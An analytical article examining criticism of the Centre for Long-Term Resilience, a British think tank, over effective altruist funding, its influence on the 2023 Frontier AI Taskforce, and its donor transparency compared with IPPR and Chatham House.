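No critic of effective altruist influence on British AI policy appears to have singled out CLTR. Research on the government's AI advisers by The Citizens (2023), a journalism non-profit, does not mention it. Neither does Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which draws on that research, nor Orlowski's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), a polemic in the online magazine Spiked. These critics were attacking the donors, researchers and advisers around CLTR, so their complaints apply to CLTR only as far as its own record supports them.

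### The British dispute of 2023

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that later became the AI Security Institute. That November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its job was to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, and that a neutral body had to do this because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

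The Citizens and Byline Times doubted that the taskforce was neutral. Their best evidence concerned Paul Christiano, a member of its advisory board. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Centre, which was one of the taskforce's partners.

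David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two listed expert researchers, had about $2.3 million in grants from effective altruist funders. The Citizens counted $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are also CLTR's main funders. Byline Times writes that Krueger "personally received" the money, but grants of that size to an academic usually pay for a research group.

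Much of the rest of the case is about Google. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, founded a research institute in Quebec that took $10 million from Google. Neither fact is evidence of effective altruist influence. The Citizens connects these ties to effective altruism by arguing that large technology companies benefit when fear of a distant catastrophe distracts from the harm their products do now.

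Orlowski has better evidence that the government changed its mind. The government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs on the last of 62 pages, and two years later the government held a summit on the subject. He attributes the change to technology advisers and to effective altruists' money. But ChatGPT came out in between, and AI companies had their own access to Downing Street. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation, that an adviser arranged for the British government to hear a warning that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had already given the White House. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake of his own voice.

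CLTR's part in the change is hard to measure. It published *Future Proof* three months before the 2021 strategy, so those three paragraphs suggest it had little influence on AI policy at that point. It was more involved by 2023. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its annual report for that year covers its contributions to the Bletchley summit, so critics of the summit's agenda could reasonably have asked about CLTR too.

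### Later criticism, from outside the movement and within

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published in September 2025 by AlgorithmWatch (2025), a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, makes the fullest philosophical criticism. In it, Müller and Spielkamp object to the way longtermists use expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, if ten trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten million lives, more than almost any programme for people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp argue that such probabilities are experts' guesses, not observed frequencies, and that the method leaves out rights and dignity because nobody can put a number on them. They also argue that the method looks neutral only because almost everyone opposes human extinction.

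CLTR's case does not depend on the arithmetic, since the harm done by Covid-19 is reason enough to prepare for another pandemic. The point about neutrality applies better to CLTR. It offers ministers impartial advice, but it makes a political judgement when it decides that a possible AI catastrophe deserves more of an official's time than a biased benefits algorithm does.

In the United States, the attack came from the opposite direction. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. Open Philanthropy replied that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of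 all parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these donors stress.

Adelstein's reply answers Sacks's claim about public opinion well. Sacks's main evidence was that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, but a gap between two countries doesn't show what caused it. The reply doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt's finding about the donors, which describes CLTR's traceable income well. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials had joined the attack by September 2026. Critics of the attack called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

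Sacks accuses the movement of holding the AI industry back, but The Citizens accuses it of serving the industry, as does Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. In CLTR's record, the closest match to this second criticism is Jade Leung's time on its board while she worked for OpenAI, which ended in 2022.

By 2026 the main worry in Britain was the influence of the AI companies themselves. Dunn found £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. He describes a government that wants to adopt AI faster than any other large economy, and he mentions neither effective altruism nor CLTR. This would be a strange result if effective altruism had captured Whitehall in 2023, although the institute that Sunak founded has survived.

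Some of the criticism comes from inside the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that many effective altruists think technical safety research also makes AI more powerful, and that Anthropic's stock market listing has disillusioned some of them. The first complaint largely does not apply to CLTR, which gives policy advice and does not build or train models. Jacobin's funding figures are more relevant. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, about $490 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. Jacobin also argues that AI safety can no longer be considered neglected because Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, but that valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, not spending on safety.

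Émile Torres, who was still defending effective altruism in 2019, calls it "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). This judgement is about the movement as a whole and does not depend on anything CLTR has done.

### Whether donors steer the advice

Concentrated funding raises the worry that a think tank with two main donors will avoid displeasing either of them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's answer is to make donors accept in writing, before they give, that they will have no influence over the outcomes of its work. Its general support grants also do not pay for a particular report or conclusion.

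Open Philanthropy places its grant under two of its focus areas, which match two of CLTR's three areas of work.

| Subject | CLTR's position or activity | Open Philanthropy's focus area for the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Wanted AI among the acute risks in the National Risk Register | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Biological threats | Wanted a commitment to pursue rules on screening DNA orders | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
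| Government risk management | Recommends the "three lines" model | None |
| Nuclear weapons and extreme climate change | Counts them as extreme risks but does not work on them | None |

A critic could say that CLTR works only on those extreme risks that its largest recent donor pays for, but this match wouldn't show that the donor influenced CLTR's choices, because the donor may have picked a group that already agreed with it. Suppose a donor funds the only two think tanks out of ten that already rank AI among the gravest risks. Every think tank it funds then shares its view, though nobody there has changed their mind. An outsider would see the same match if the donor had funded two undecided think tanks and pressed them to agree.

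The same conclusion follows from probability theory. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If a donor and a think tank are 95% likely to agree whether the donor steers the think tank's views or selects it for views it already holds, their agreement doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

CLTR was already working on AI and biosecurity in 2021, three years before Open Philanthropy's first traceable grant to it, so that grant cannot explain why it chose those subjects, although the hope of future money might have played a part. The dates don't rule out Tallinn's influence as clearly, because his first known grant came in the same half-year as *Future Proof*. The critics have not shown that CLTR changed a position after a grant or that a donor asked it to alter a draft, either of which would be better evidence of steering.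 However, a written promise cannot stop staff from guessing what a donor would like to read when a large grant is due to end in 2027.

Donors also have power because they choose which think tanks to fund. A think tank that thought the danger from AI was exaggerated would struggle to get money from a funder focused on that danger, and might never grow to fifteen staff. Donors can therefore change which advice reaches ministers without changing any adviser's opinion. Donors outside effective altruism have this power too. The Tony Blair Institute, which has pressed the government to adopt AI, gets most of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, an American technology entrepreneur, according to Dunn.

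The problem could get worse. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on two AI companies listing their shares, and Torres expects Anthropic's listing to bring effective altruist causes billions of dollars. If some of that money reached CLTR, people whose wealth depends on AI companies would be paying for advice on how to regulate them. A promise about the outcomes of CLTR's work would then matter more, and outsiders would have more reason to ask how CLTR enforces it.

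### Whether one network narrows what government hears

People who have studied and worked together, with money from the same donors, may carry the same worries into every job they take. CLTR's record partly supports this fear. Its 2021 report, *Future Proof*, had eleven authors, six of whom have been directors or employees of CLTR at some point. One of the six, Leung, later went into government, and Hamish Hobbs came to CLTR after working for government and organisations close to effective altruism.

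CLTR also helps place outside experts in government, which gives it some say in whom officials listen to. Müller and Spielkamp object to a similar scheme in Washington. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp call this a channel of direct influence, but they do not identify anything Heinrich did differently because of Katz.

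The best British evidence of narrowing is the government's decision in 2023 to disband the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked on everyday uses of data and algorithms. One former member told The Record, a news site, that the taskforce had a different idea of safety, centred on generative AI and longer-term security issues it had "yet to really define". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who also served on the board, called the emphasis on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "a misleading framing".

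The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee still heard from Lawrence. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him appearing that September alongside the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. The taskforce's advisory board was also more mixed than its critics implied. Besides Christiano, Bengio and Clifford, it included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, two national security officials and the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, according to Computer Weekly. But none of these seven people is best known for work on discrimination, employment or data rights, so the critics were right that some kinds of expertise were missing.

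CLTR is hard to blame for that gap. Ministers chose the board, and Jess Whittlestone, who ran CLTR's AI policy work at the time, had advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. CLTR's joint report with the Alan Turing Institute (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023) also involved specialists from outside its usual circle.

Orlowski reports a more general pressure. An unnamed Whitehall insider told him that questioning whether AI had really made much progress could end a career. That is one source, and Dunn's sources describe AI enthusiasts gaining ground in the same offices two years later. A record of whom officials consulted would be better evidence than either account. Departments publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but not most of those held by officials below the top ranks, and much of CLTR's work is advising officials directly.

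### Whether outsiders can see enough

Who Funds You?, the main British rating of think tanks' openness, grades them from A to E on how fully they disclose their donors. openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* (2023) covered 64 think tanks, but not CLTR. The project now concentrates on the most influential think tanks and those with the worst records, according to Who Funds You?'s *The Ratings*.

Who Funds You?'s published criteria still allow a rough estimate of the grade CLTR would get. For an A, a think tank must name everyone who gave £5,000 or more in the year and state each exact amount. A B requires the names of donors who supplied at least 85% of that money, and a C at least 50%, with the amounts given in bands. All three grades also require a figure for annual income. The unnamed foundation supplied about 30% of CLTR's traceable income up to 2022, so on that record CLTR would not get an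 A or a B. It could get a C if its own publications gave its total income and enough detail about the other donors. Who Funds You?'s *FAQs* advise treating think tanks with a C "with some caution", because they may still leave out significant funders.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) and Chatham House are examples of charities with fuller disclosure. IPPR is closer in size to the Centre than Chatham House, a much larger charity that studies international affairs.

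| | CLTR | IPPR's *How we are funded* | Chatham House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | Not in its filed accounts | £2.7 million in the 2023 audit | £20 million in the 2023 audit |
| Information on funders | Annual report on activities and funders | Annual report on how it raises and spends its income | Public list of donors, regularly updated |
| Who Funds You? grade | Not in the 2023 audit | A, according to IPPR | B in 2023 |

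CLTR's annual reports also come out late, so a donor's name can take almost two years to appear. CLTR is still more open than many of its peers. openDemocracy could not find a clear income figure for 19 of the 64 think tanks, and it judged eight of the 14 most influential opaque. CLTR's two main funders publish their grants, but this doesn't identify donors who prefer to stay anonymous.

openDemocracy also wants the law to treat some think tanks as lobbyists. A think tank would have to register if it took more than a set sum from one source, perhaps £85,000, and promoted policies "beneficial to that source" to ministers or officials. Open Philanthropy's grant is worth about sixteen times that sum each year. Whether CLTR would have to register depends on what "beneficial" means, since a donor gains no obvious profit from a better pandemic plan but may gain a great deal from the right AI rules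 if it holds shares in AI companies.

Even an A grade would cover only CLTR's funding. Outsiders still would not know what CLTR advises officials in private, or how often officials take the advice. CLTR could publish much of that once a policy has been settled.
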